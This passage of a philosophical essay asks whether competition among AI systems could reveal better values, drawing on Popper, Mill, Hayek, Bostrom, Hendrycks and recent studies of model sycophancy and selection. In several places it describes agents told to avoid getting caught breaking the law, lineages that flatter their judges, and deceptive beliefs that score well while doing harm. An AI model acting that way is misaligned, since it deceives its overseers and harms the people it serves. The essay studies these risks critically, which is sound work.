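Popper says that a reasonable discussion takes two parties, and that each must be ready to learn from the other. If one party were an AI government that thought a thousand times as fast as its critics, a four-year term would give it the equivalent of four thousand years to think. By the time its critics had published a report on one decision, it could have made a million others and written a hundred-page answer to every paragraph of the report.

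Persuasion would probably run mostly from AI systems to people. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults changed many of their verdicts on moral dilemmas after receiving counterarguments from a large language model. People's moral views can therefore shift in a short exchange with a machine that has nothing at stake. The experiment had no comparison group that received counterarguments from a human, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually persuasive.

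Deutsch answers the point about speed by arguing that human brains can think anything an AGI can, given enough time and memory, and that technology can equalise both. But an AGI would speed up as soon as someone installed faster hardware, and nobody can yet do the same for a brain. Until they can, elections and courts would have to work while AGIs think faster than people.

Popper would probably also say (this too is a reconstruction) that open societies already let the weak criticise the strong. A patient can sue a hospital that knows far more medicine than she does, because she can hire a lawyer and an expert witness. People could similarly hire AGIs to argue their side. This is a good answer if some AGIs will take the case and people can tell which of them are competent and honest.

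Numbers are a harder problem for Deutsch than speed, because Popper's method of removing rulers by vote was designed for citizens who can't copy themselves before an election. Imagine a country with 60 million human voters and 10 million AGI citizens. If each AGI makes six copies of itself, AGIs will have 70 million votes, and humans will no longer be able to vote out a government that the AGIs support. Deutsch points out that copying is expensive, because an AGI has to share its hardware and other possessions with the copy. He also compares someone who uses copies to escape punishment to a gangster who sends minions, and says the law can deal with both. He might favour one vote per family of copies, but if each copy is a person, that rule would deny most of them the equal rights that he hopes will keep the peace.

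### Whether present models change their views for reasons

One way to test whether a model responds to reasons is to pressure it without giving any. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models, most of them fairly old, that experts or most people favoured one of two answers, without explaining why. On factual questions, strong pressure of this kind corrected 40% of wrong answers and changed 32% of right answers to wrong ones. On moral questions, both figures were 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish helpful moral pressure from harmful pressure.

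That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the models' answers before any pressure matched the moral benchmark 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure towards the benchmark and pressure away from it will work about equally well. Still, models often changed a moral answer merely because they were told that others disagreed, though how often varied widely. Under misleading pressure, GPT-4o-mini changed 68% of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark, while Llama-3.1-70B changed only 10%.

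Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used real arguments and also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models gave verdicts on moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, then read an argument for a different verdict. The models closed 30 to 50% of the gap when the argument favoured a position one or two points away, but only 7 to 24% when it was four or more points away. This effect of distance hardly shrank when Wang and Koch controlled for how persuasive each argument was, so weaker arguments for the distant positions don't explain it. The models also gave more weight to a view when the experimenters presented it as the model's own earlier answer. In group discussions, the more capable models held out against a majority but gave in when all three others opposed them.

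People do all these things too, and Wang and Koch based the experiments on classic findings in human psychology. Deutsch could fairly say the same tests would show that humans don't revise their values through argument either. Popper never expected individuals to be impartial. He wanted theories to have stubborn defenders as well as critics, and relied on public discussion between them.

There is also evidence that models respond to an argument's content. *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that one-sided arguments shifted models' answers to controversial questions, and that the content of the arguments consistently explained the shifts. However, Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that detailed reasoning made models more likely to give way even when its conclusion was wrong. Models also accepted a counterargument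 more readily when a user raised it in reply than when they saw both answers side by side. Courts have long dealt with this problem by always hearing both sides, and Popper wanted to extend that rule to opinions in general.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) comes closest to testing whether AI systems can improve their values by arguing among themselves. A model wrote competing arguments about moral dilemmas, each from an assigned ethical theory such as utilitarianism. It then judged the arguments itself, and training rewarded the better ones. Afterwards the model changed its verdict only half as often when the same dilemma came in a different form, but its judgment had not improved. It was just as sycophantic as before, accepted a questioner's framing more readily, and was less accurate on moral benchmarks. The other legal rule that Popper borrowed is that nobody is a good judge in a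 case to which they are a party, and this model judged only arguments it had written itself.

This would not trouble Deutsch, because he denies that present AIs are people. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments*, applies his view to language models and compares the belief that a mind will appear in them to the old belief that maggots arise from meat. If this view is right, the evidence has no bearing on AGIs, but his argument also gives no reason to let today's lineages work out their own values. He says himself that narrowing a present-day AI's goals does it no harm.

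Deutsch wrote that in 2019, with Siri and chess programs as his examples. Current models will discuss the ethics of a request at length and sometimes refuse it, which makes the line harder to draw. He doesn't trust the Turing test to draw it, and he thinks the idea of a test for disobedience is paradoxical. He expects us to recognize an AGI when we see one. On his view, retraining a model's values is ordinary engineering until the model becomes a person and brainwashing from then on, but he has no test for when it becomes one.

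## What an evaluator does, and whether it must be human

Judging an experiment of living involves several tasks, and different parties can do them. Deutsch would let an AI settle its own values once it is a person and leave them to engineers until then, which treats judging as a single right that a being either has or lacks.

Suppose a hospital puts its night nurses on four long shifts a week instead of five shorter ones. The nurses live with the result. A statistician compares their ward with a similar one at another hospital that kept the old shifts. Somebody has to set the standard by deciding how much the nurses' sleep matters relative to the wage bill and the number of wrong doses. The hospital board can continue or end the new shifts, and other boards decide whether to copy them. Because the manager who thought of the scheme would like it to succeed, an independent auditor is useful.

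Each skipped task can cause a different problem. If nobody asks the nurses, the board may keep a scheme that saves money and makes them ill. Without the other ward to compare against, the hospital may credit the shifts with a fall in errors that new software caused. One party can't easily do all five tasks, because the people who live with a scheme have trouble standing apart from it.

Mill, Hayek and Popper rely on evaluators for different tasks. Hayek has two columns here because his account of markets depends on judges, while his account of evolved rules hardly does.

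| Task | Mill | Hayek's market | Hayek's evolved rules | Popper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the result | The experimenter, at his own risk | Buyers and sellers | Members of the group, who need not notice it | Citizens, for policies; nobody, for scientific theories |
| Comparing it with alternatives | Onlookers, and people who have lived both ways | Each buyer, at the going price | Nobody | Critics and voters |
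| Supplying the standard | Experienced judges | Each buyer | Nobody; growth and survival decide | Anyone, if others may criticise it |
| Power over what continues or spreads | Everyone, through free imitation | Whoever has money | Nobody in particular | Voters, who can dismiss a government |
| Standing apart | Onlookers, partly | Not required | Not required | Required, since nobody should judge his own case |

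No entry in the table refers to a species. All three writers assumed that the judges would be human, so they had no reason to ask whether their arguments depended on that assumption. Mill's argument does depend on a related condition, that the people who learn from an experiment resemble those who tried it.

### Learning from a life unlike one's own

Mill doubted that it is easier to fit a man with a life than with a coat. He thought that if a person has tolerable sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best simply "because it is his own mode". He also compared people to plants, which can't all thrive in the same climate. Because of such differences, someone else's experiment tells me how to live only so far as we are alike in whatever made it go well or badly, and I would learn almost nothing from the experiment of a creature very unlike me.

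We can add this likeness condition to the toy calculation from the start. Let ρ be the correlation between how good a way of life is for the experimenters and how good it would be for me. If I can learn about my own life from the trials only through what they show about the experimenters' lives, my expected gain from copying the winner is theirs multiplied by ρ. In the earlier example with *r* at 0.5, the best of a hundred ways of life was worth about 1.25 standard deviations to the experimenters. At a ρ of 0.2, it is worth only about 0.25 to me. The best of ten tried by people much more like me, with a ρ of 0.8, is worth about 0.6. So I can learn more from a few experiments by people like me than from a great many by people unlike me. If ρ is negative, I should avoid whatever suits the experimenters.

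Mill also valued differences between people's lives. This is compatible with the previous point, because very different lives are a good source of ideas even though they are a poor source of verdicts.

Suppose an AI lineage has found, over many trials, that it does best when it settles disputes by drawing lots and deletes each day's memories at midnight. A human village might learn something from the lots, since quarrels waste time and goodwill for almost anybody who has to work with others, but not from the deletions. Deleting memories may suit a system that pays for storage and can look everything up again, but a person who forgot each day would lose all her friends. To tell which practice might suit them, the villagers need to know why each one worked. Even then, it would be sensible to try drawing lots for a year to check that it works for them.

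AI systems have the same problem in learning from people. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns against simply applying current human norms to digital minds, because they may be so different from us. For example, if a system promises to do a week's work and then makes a thousand copies of itself, human experience offers little guidance on which of them must do the work.

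Because language models learn from human writing, it is easy to overestimate how much they resemble people. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, researchers trained pieces of text to be as attractive as possible to a model when it chose between alternatives. The text for one model, Qwen 2.5 72B, describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, soft grass under bare feet, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. The model has no body, so it can't walk on grass or drink tea. It probably learned from human writing to rank these things highly. A model can therefore state preferences much like ours even if almost nothing that benefits us could benefit it. The likeness condition requires a resemblance in what is beneficial, so similar stated preferences are not enough to meet it.

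Copies of a single model meet the condition almost perfectly, so each could learn a lot from another's trial, but they would also tend to try the same things.

### Four worlds without people

If AI systems acted without any human involvement, whether competition could still reveal better values would depend on which of the five tasks those systems did.

In the bleakest version, the systems feel nothing, want nothing and simply spread. Factories build factories, and the designs that copy themselves fastest fill the most space. After a million years the designs might be so well engineered that a human engineer who saw them could learn a lot about building factories. But nothing has gone well or badly for anybody, and selection has taken place without evaluation, because no one has compared one arrangement with another and found it better.

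Suppose instead that the systems have experiences and live in a thousand settlements with different customs. Any system may spend a year in another settlement, keep its memories and stay if it likes. A settlement that everyone leaves ends. Here the residents live with the results of the customs, compare them, judge them by their own standards and decide what continues. A newcomer can also look at a settlement with some detachment, at least for the first few months.

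In this world, a system could copy itself, live two whole lives at once and, if engineers knew how to merge the two sets of memories, compare them. No person can do that, and it would come much closer to Mill's test by experienced judges than any human life does. Living a certain way would still change what the system likes, a difficulty that Anderson and Fuerstein stressed in the human case. The comparison would also fail if a settlement could edit its residents' minds so that they never wished to leave.

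A third possibility is that people train AI judges on a very large number of human verdicts, then withdraw and let the judges decide which lineages continue. The judges can compare lineages, have power over them, and stand apart if they belong to none of them. Their standard comes from us indirectly. It will be most reliable for cases similar to those people have already judged, and least reliable for new ways of life, which are the reason for experimenting. For example, a judge trained on European verdicts from 1700 would have handled theft quite sensibly but would probably have found little wrong with serfdom.

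*ProgressGym* (2024), a project that tries to teach AI systems from past moral change, acknowledges that learning from historical data may only strengthen moral concepts people already have, and that it is unclear how new ones would emerge. The paper suggests that AI systems might also do moral philosophy. This could help, but someone would then have to judge the philosophy. Lineages may also learn to please the judges instead of living well, and experiments on current AI judges give some idea of how easily this happens.

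Finally, the founders might set a standard that no one may ever change, such as the fewest quarrels per thousand residents. Machines count the quarrels, and the calmest lineages get more resources. This society could become very good at avoiding quarrels. If the calmest lineages turned out to be those whose members had stopped caring about anything, some residents might notice, but they could do nothing about it.

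A fixed standard is excellent if the founders got it right, because it can't decay. But the experimental argument rests on the premise that nobody knows what is best, so anyone who accepts it has little basis for claiming that the founders did. It is more consistent to fix something narrower, such as every resident's right to leave, and let the residents keep arguing about what makes a settlement good.

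None of these worlds contains humans, but they differ enormously in what could be discovered in them. The settlements meet nearly all of the argument's requirements, while the world of spreading factories meets none.

### Must the evaluator be human?

Some people hold that only humans can do the judging, because the standard is human. Suppose a society of AI systems agreed, after a thousand years of trials, that moss mattered more than anything else. A woman who heard this would learn what the systems had come to care about. To count it as a discovery about what is worth caring about, she would need some reason to think they had changed their minds for the better, and she could assess that only by standards she already had. She would still be relying on her own judgement if she let somebody else decide.

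That seems right, but it shows only that a human who asks the question must use a human standard in accepting an answer, not that humans must do all five tasks. For example, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that one way to assess whether fish can suffer is to look for lasting changes in behaviour after an injury and see whether painkillers reduce them. The belief that pain is bad comes from us, but only the fish can supply the evidence. If an AI system could suffer, we would be in the same position, and by our own standard we should pay attention to it.

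A simpler argument for human judges is that AI systems are not conscious. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026), who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, writes that AIs don't feel or suffer, have no innate preferences, and must remain that way if humanity is to flourish. He fears that a system which believed it had rights might be impossible to control. Gardels (2026), in *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, presents the neuroscientist Anil Seth's case that consciousness is inseparable from life. If Seth is right, the thousand settlements are impossible on computers as we know them. They would be like the spreading factories, but with residents who talked about experiences they did not have. Anyone who believes this has a very strong reason not to let AI systems judge one another's lives without us.

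The rival view is that any being can be an evaluator if it has a stake in the result and the power to choose. Escaped slaves were good judges of slavery because of what they had lived through and risked. Being human made that experience possible, but it isn't an additional reason to believe them. On this view, it would be arbitrary to apply Mill's test of experienced judges to people but not to an AI system that had really lived in two ways and chosen between them.

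Having a stake qualifies a being to report how its own life is going, but little else. A system might know exactly what it is like to live by cheating its neighbours, and enjoy it. The same problem arises with people, since the planters had a stake in slavery. So the second view also requires that those who bear the costs are heard, and that somebody weighs their testimony against the beneficiaries'. It also depends on our being able to tell which AI systems have a stake at all.

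Hayek's theory of evolved rules and part of Hanson's proposal both suggest doing without an evaluator. The case for this is serious. A moral rule has more effects than anyone can trace, powerful people usually appoint the judges, and a confident judge may abolish a custom whose benefits nobody has noticed. A rule that has lasted through famines and wars has also been tested in ways that no committee would have thought of.

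Without an evaluator, "better" can only mean lasting longer or spreading further. Someone who recommends unjudged competition because it will produce good values is already judging its overall outcome, and needs evidence that the values that last are also worth having.

The second position seems the most defensible of the three, provided that it claims only that human membership is unnecessary.

### AI systems as judges of their own lives

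In *AI Wellbeing*, a philosophical paper with the same title as the Center's study, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that having a stake doesn't require consciousness.

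## When survival tracks value and when it does not

Competition that nobody judges could still turn out well if the values that spread happened to be good ones. An equation that the population geneticist George Price worked out around 1970 shows what this would require. Suppose someone has stated a standard and scored every variant by it. Let *v* be a variant's score and *w* its fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves. Then

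change in average *v* = Cov(*w*, *v*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*v*) / *w̄*

Here *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *v*), is positive when better variants tend to leave more copies and negative when they tend to leave fewer. Δ*v* is the difference in worth between a variant and its copies, and E is the average over all variants. Multiplying by *w* gives more weight to variants with many copies. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of anything that changes a variant's worth during copying, such as retraining.

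In a hypothetical population, three equally common lineages of medical assistants score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on how well their patients do, for an average of 0.5. If hospitals favor the assistants whose patients do better, the lineages might leave 3, 2 and 1 copies, which raises the average to 0.633. If lineages instead grow by capturing computing time, and the assistants that use the least of it on patients capture the most, the copy numbers are reversed and the average falls to 0.367, even though no assistant has become worse.

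| What decides the number of copies | Copies left (*v* = 0.9, 0.5, 0.1) | Effect of selection | Effect of copying | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 3, 2, 1 | +0.133 | 0 | 0.633 |
| Resource capture | 1, 2, 3 | −0.133 | 0 | 0.367 |
| People's choices, with a loss of 0.15 at each copying | 3, 2, 1 | +0.133 | −0.15 | 0.483 |

In the last row, the hospitals choose well but still end up slightly worse off than they began. Another round would make them even worse off. If the lineages leave copies in the same proportions again, copying subtracts another 0.15 while selection adds only 0.095, because the best lineage already makes up half the population and there is less left to weed out.

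Even without such losses, selection could never raise the average above 0.9, the score of the best lineage at the start, because it only spreads values that already exist. Anything better has to come from a change during copying, so the experimental argument needs a supply of new variants as well as a way to choose among them.

### What the equation leaves open

*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) derives the equation and explains that the trait it tracks, *v*, can be "essentially anything we can measure". The arithmetic is the same whether *v* stands for kindness or for the number of paperclips a system makes, so somebody has to choose the standard before the equation can show whether things are improving.

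The answer is trivial if *v* is defined as fitness itself. The first term then becomes the variance of *w* divided by its average, which can't be negative. Selection would seem to improve matters wherever it operates, but only because "better" would mean "leaves more copies".

Some biologists dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank quotes critics who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than your opponent. He agrees that it is a mathematical identity, true of any population with ancestors and descendants, but thinks it is useful for separating selection from everything else. That helps here because someone who expects competition to improve the values of AI systems, as Hanson does for AI cultures, has to expect one of the two terms to be positive and explain why.

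A past positive covariance between a trait and fitness does little to explain why the trait spread, because, as *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* points out, something else may cause both. Suppose a rich company makes kind assistants and advertises them heavily. The assistants spread, but perhaps only because of the advertising, and they could lose ground as soon as a rival with a bigger advertising budget appeared.

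*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) shows that test scores may be weak evidence of how much good the winners do. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a test score and a true value, which measures the good or harm it does in the world. Models that do better on the test leave more copies. The average true value ended at about zero (−0.028) when the two numbers were unrelated and at 0.398 when they were perfectly correlated. The final test scores were nearly the same in every case, at around 0.39 to 0.43, so someone who saw only the scores couldn't have told these outcomes apart.

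Selection on the uninformative test also did some damage. By Eicher's formula, a quarter of the beliefs should have been deceptive at first, meaning they scored well but did harm. By the end, about 35% were deceptive, because selection had removed beliefs that scored badly, whether or not they were harmful. Harsher selection mostly brought the population to the same state sooner.

### How good values could lose

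In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) uses the term "Panglossian view" for the belief that evolution will keep leading in good directions because it has done so until now. He thinks this record is weak evidence, because even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, the survivors on the rest would still look back on a long history of progress. And even if that progress was close to inevitable, the conditions that produced it may not last.

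He describes two ways in which evolution could keep producing more complex and intelligent forms while everything we care about disappeared. Both begin with uploads, human minds copied into computers. In one, uploads find it cheaper to rent skills than to have their own. They rent a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one that makes their personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be an immensely rich society of specialised modules in which nobody is conscious.

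In the other, the workers remain conscious but do only dull work, because humour, friendship, games and art no longer help anyone leave copies. People may do many of these apparently useless things now because good dancing or witty talk is a hard-to-fake sign of health or intelligence. Bostrom doubts that their value as signals would preserve them. Many of these displays evolved to attract mates, whom uploads wouldn't need in order to reproduce. Auditors might inspect a mind directly, as lenders today prefer bank statements to designer suits. And some displays that do survive may be worthless, like the contests in which Kwakiutl chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

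Like Hayek, he denies that whatever survives must be good. A plague that killed every mammal would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good result.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes a more general mechanism in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He imagines rats arriving on an island with so much food that they have time to make art. Their numbers grow until food is short, and then a sect that gives up art to spend longer foraging loses fewer of its young. After enough generations there is no art on the island, and any sect that revives it dies out. Alexander thinks the same thing can happen whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who do so get ahead, and the rest have to follow. Everyone's relative position ends up about the same as before, but the thing they valued is gone.

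Hendrycks applies natural selection to AI companies and their products. He argues that it may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to favour selfishness. The most influential AI agents are therefore likely to be selfish, meaning that they would pursue their own interests with little regard for people, even if nobody designed them to.

In the process he imagines, a company lets an AI agent write its advertisements and stops checking them after a year without mistakes. Later it gives the agent a bank account and a vague instruction to plan the next campaign. Competitors have to do the same to keep up. Some tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so it will sometimes win where the first kind can't. Companies copy what works, and an AI generation can be very short, so agents of the second kind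 could spread quickly. One careful developer can't prevent this, because less careful developers will build agents that outcompete its own.

The weak point in Hendrycks's argument is the inference that an agent with more options will be copied more. An agent that is willing to break the law has more ways to make money, but customers may trust it less, and a court may shut it down along with every other copy of the same model. Whether breaking the law leads to more copies depends on how often someone catches it and what the consequences are. Hendrycks accepts that institutions can change this, and recommends constraining agents, designing their motivations carefully, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

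All three accounts describe situations in which the covariance is negative because those with the good trait leave fewer copies. They show that this could happen, but not that it usually does. Bostrom says he isn't predicting his two scenarios and only wants to undermine confidence that things will go well.

His remedy is to change *w* while leaving *v* as it is. Society could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that live well, so that living well no longer put them at a disadvantage. But a single country couldn't keep this up, because countries without the tax would grow faster. He concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, which might be anything from a democratic world government to a widely shared moral code.

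This would be a drastic step for anyone who began from the premise that nobody knows what is best. A singleton with a mistaken standard would have no rival whose success could reveal the mistake. Bostrom answers that it could allow a lot of experimentation within its borders and intervene only if a development turned malignant. That is reasonable if the singleton can recognise malignant developments and its subjects can correct it when it fails to.

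### What has held the bad cases back

Alexander gives four explanations for why so much art and kindness remains if competition destroys whatever isn't useful for winning. First, there have been spare resources, as there were for the first rats on the island. Second, bodies have limits, so even a slave owner who cared only about profit had to let slaves eat and sleep. Third, people coordinate through laws and customs. Fourth, much of the competition in modern societies is for the approval of customers, workers and voters.

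Alexander illustrates the last point with a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. To make a profit, its owner has to grow coffee that Americans want to drink and offer wages that Ethiopians will accept, so competition serves both groups. But it stops protecting them when what is profitable is no longer good for them. If a pesticide raises the yield but makes drinkers ill without their knowing the cause, the plantation that uses it will outcompete the others. If a robot can pick coffee more cheaply than workers, the owner no longer has any reason to attract them. Alexander expects technology to keep creating cases like these.

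Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic, and that niceness can win if we assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%. A little unselfishness can tip a close decision, and it makes people much more willing to shun cheats. But it would not have saved Alexander's artistic rats, because the generous sects had fewer surviving young. The argument works best where competition is mild or where unselfish people can reward one another.

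Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models when selection would favour AI systems that help people. In the model, each running copy of an AI system either spends some of its resources on a service to humans or puts everything into making more copies. Occasionally a fault strikes all the copies in a lineage at once, because they share weights and infrastructure, and people then restore some of them. Helping leaves slightly fewer resources for copying in normal times, but if people prefer to restore the copies that helped, it protects the lineage when a fault strikes.

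Suppose people offer no reward except restoration. Let *p* be the chance of a disaster in each generation and *c* the cost of helping, as a fraction of a copy's resources. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. Let *h* be the lineage's capacity to restore itself, relative to the human capacity to restore it. The share of copies that help in the fastest-growing lineage is

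*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and never more than one. The formula needs *s* to be above one half, since otherwise people don't favour the helpful copies at all.

With a 2% chance of disaster and a 10% cost of helping, the share is 20% if people never restore the wrong copy and the lineage can't restore itself. If *s* drops to 0.9, the share is about 8%. Below roughly 0.86 it is zero. It also falls to zero, even when people choose perfectly, once the lineage's own capacity for restoration is about a fifth of the human one. (If people also reward helpful copies in normal times, and the extra reward covers the cost, selection favours helping all the time.)

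The model also shows that selection favours helpfulness to humanity only if people single out the helpful lineages. If one lineage ends malaria, people become healthier and richer and can buy more computers, but they may run any lineage on them. The benefit raises every lineage's *w* equally, so it adds nothing to the covariance, while only the lineage that did the work has spent resources on it.

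Humans may not keep checking which systems really helped. Lo and Zhao find that selection can eliminate this habit, because one person does the work of checking and everybody shares the benefit. They also find that the amount of help selection favours may be too small for humans to survive. They define alignment by behaviour, so a lineage that helped people purely for the insurance would count as fully aligned until it no longer needed them.

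In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe a lineage whose environment rewards finishing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Copies that make the wrong choice leave no successors. If every copy always does the task, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

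Selection has fitted the lineage closely to its surroundings, but the calculation would be the same if we replaced "following a rule of conduct" with "flattering the inspector". Brennan and colleagues themselves warn that agents can learn bad behaviour from a badly designed or manipulated environment as effectively as they learn good behaviour from a good one.

### Millidge's case for optimism

In the December 2025 keynote that introduced his view of AI competition, Millidge challenges the claim that fierce competition strips away everything except the drive to win. His first example is plankton, which exist in a great many kinds even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. Under those conditions, one might expect a single super-plankton to have replaced all the others.

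Millidge attributes this to frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness depends on how common it is. When one species does very well, others benefit from specialising in countering it. Its advantage shrinks, and rarer species with different strategies gain. He compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against whoever is about to take over. He expects something similar among AIs, because being stronger than any other AI falls far short of being stronger than all the others combined.

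This is a good argument that competition can preserve variety, but it doesn't show that the variety will be worth having. Specialists can exploit good traits as easily as bad ones. If a trusting lineage became common, others would benefit from specialising in cheating it, just as parasites do well on whatever host is plentiful.

Millidge argues that cooperators beat those who fight alone, but a group still has to stop its own members from cheating. Trust, honour and a sense of justice help prevent cheating, and he thinks societies of AIs may well need something like them. He adds that liberalism spread partly because societies that let people disagree and still trade with each other outcompeted most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

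He acknowledges that AIs might differ from people. If they could read one another's minds, they would hardly need trust. Two AIs might merge instead of cooperating. An AI that cared only about paperclips and one that cared only about staplers would have less to trade than two people with dozens of interests each.

Several people who commented on the talk thought that even successful cooperation would be the wrong kind of thing. The one who distinguished it from real friendship said that as a boy he learned to ask his parents to drive him places, and gave up the habit almost as soon as it stopped being useful. He thought caring about a friend for the friend's own sake was different from following rules of thumb about when to cooperate, which are habits like his that any reasonably clever agent revises when circumstances change.

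Another commenter doubted that the cooperation would include us. Corporations keep agreements and guard their reputations, which is useful to people, but a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third pointed to how humans have treated other species, despite cooperating quite well with others of similar power. Another objection was that recognisable values are not necessarily good ones, since we can recognise loyalty and honour in a criminal gang.

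Millidge conceded much of this, accepting that cooperation could be likely without involving humans or matching the values we think of as good. His point that human evolution produced goodness still seems right, and it refutes the claim that fierce competition must always destroy everything of value. But human evolution is one favourable case, and Bostrom's warning about survivors applies to it, because creatures with no concept of goodness wouldn't be discussing whether competition had produced it.

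### Useful values and true ones

Using human evolution as the favourable case raises a further difficulty, because the values we use to call the result good are part of that result. Philosophers have built evolutionary debunking arguments on this fact. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain them with an example. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

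Debunkers think natural selection worked like a pill of this kind. It shaped our values by favouring those that helped our ancestors leave descendants, whether or not they were true. Factual beliefs are less exposed to this argument, because believing that there is a lion behind a bush is useful mainly when there is one. But believing that your own children matter more than anyone else's helps you leave descendants whether or not they do. Sharon Street concludes that if moral truths exist independently of us, it is extremely unlikely that our values track them. Richard Joyce argues that we can explain our moral sense by its role in fostering cooperation, without supposing that there are any moral truths.

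If this is right about us, it applies at least as strongly to AI systems that compete without anyone judging them. Suppose a trillion of them competed for a thousand years and all came to believe in keeping promises. We would learn that keeping promises helped them compete in their conditions. Their agreement wouldn't be independent evidence that keeping promises is right, just as it wouldn't be if they had all taken a pill that caused the belief.

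However, Dale and Saad call the standing of these arguments "extremely controversial". Some philosophers reject them because the arguments seem to discredit too many of our other beliefs. Narrower versions target only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines egoism but not concern for everyone's welfare. The most sweeping version would also undermine the pessimists' view, because if all evolved values are unjustified, so is the judgement that a world of endless drudgery would be bad.

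Street responds that moral truths depend on our attitudes, so creatures with a different evolutionary history would have different moral truths. On this view, human values can be correct even though evolution shaped them. But the view offers little to anyone who hopes to learn better values from competing AIs, because the AIs' values might be correct for them but not for us.

The spread of a value isn't by itself a reason to think it true, just as Ada's copying of Ben didn't show that she liked his method. This holds however most of these disputes are resolved.

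### Will values keep affecting who wins?

The discussion so far has assumed that a lineage's values affect how many copies it leaves. Some people expect this link to break, because they think a sufficiently intelligent system that loved poetry would realise that writing poems now would put it behind. It would therefore work as hard as its most ruthless rival and write its poems after it had won. If it could also build successors that shared its love of poetry exactly, competition would have no effect on its values. Both terms in Price's equation would be zero, and the initial mixture of values among AI systems could last indefinitely.

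Others reply that making faithful successors slows a lineage's growth. The poetry lover has to test each new design before trusting it, whereas a lineage that accepts any powerful successor can skip the tests. Suppose the poetry lover therefore leaves 1.9 copies per generation, while the careless lineage leaves 2. After twenty generations the careless lineage will be about 2.8 times as numerous, and after a hundred nearly 170 times. Its values will also drift, which gives selection new variants to act on. Proponents of this view also point out that the human societies that tried hardest to control their members' beliefs have not become the most powerful.

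Defenders of the first view answer that human values are unstable largely because people die and can't read one another's minds, and AIs needn't have either problem. Alternatively, a single system might become powerful enough to end the competition, but its parts could still compete with one another. Millidge describes "mind cancer", in which some of the minds inside a larger one start reproducing for themselves, as cells do in a tumour.

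Nobody can settle this yet, since it depends on how much effort it will take to check a successor's values. The plan to postpone the poetry also requires the competition to end at some point. If rivals keep appearing, there will always be a reason to wait longer, and a system that postpones its poems forever behaves the same way as one that never cared about poetry.

The experimental argument would not be helped either if values had no effect on competitive success. Competition would not select against good or bad values. A lineage's victory would show only that it was good at competing, and the future would depend on the values developers had given their systems before the competition began.

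## Evidence from AI systems that compete for approval

AI models today spread largely because people choose them. Customers subscribe to one chatbot and cancel another, companies switch coding agents, and developers train new models partly on what users liked about the old ones. If competition can bring out values that serve people, it should do so here, where users can judge the products.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides the best theoretical support for this hope. It proves that, under certain conditions, a user can do almost as well with several models that each serve somebody else as with one model that fully shares her aims.

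In one of their examples, a judge has to convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability two-thirds. Two advisers know the truth, one working for the prosecution and one for the defence. Suppose both are AI models. The table gives the value each party puts on each outcome.

| Outcome | Prosecution model | Defence model | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendant convicted | 2 | 0 | 2 |
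| Innocent defendant convicted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guilty defendant acquitted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Innocent defendant acquitted | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The prosecution model's scores always favour a conviction and the defence model's always favour an acquittal, so the judge can't fully trust either model. But in every row their scores add up to the judge's, because the biases cancel and leave a total that favours the correct verdict.

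The convex hull of a group of models is the set of all weighted averages of their scores. Collina and colleagues require the user's own scores to lie in or near it. Let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be the value that model *i* puts on the user taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value she puts on it herself. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that

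|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. (In the courtroom, equal weights give exactly half the judge's scores. A difference of scale like this does no harm.)

The developers move first by committing to how their models will answer, as they do when they release a model. The user sees how the models behave, works out the best way to question them, and acts. Collina and colleagues study the equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own model.

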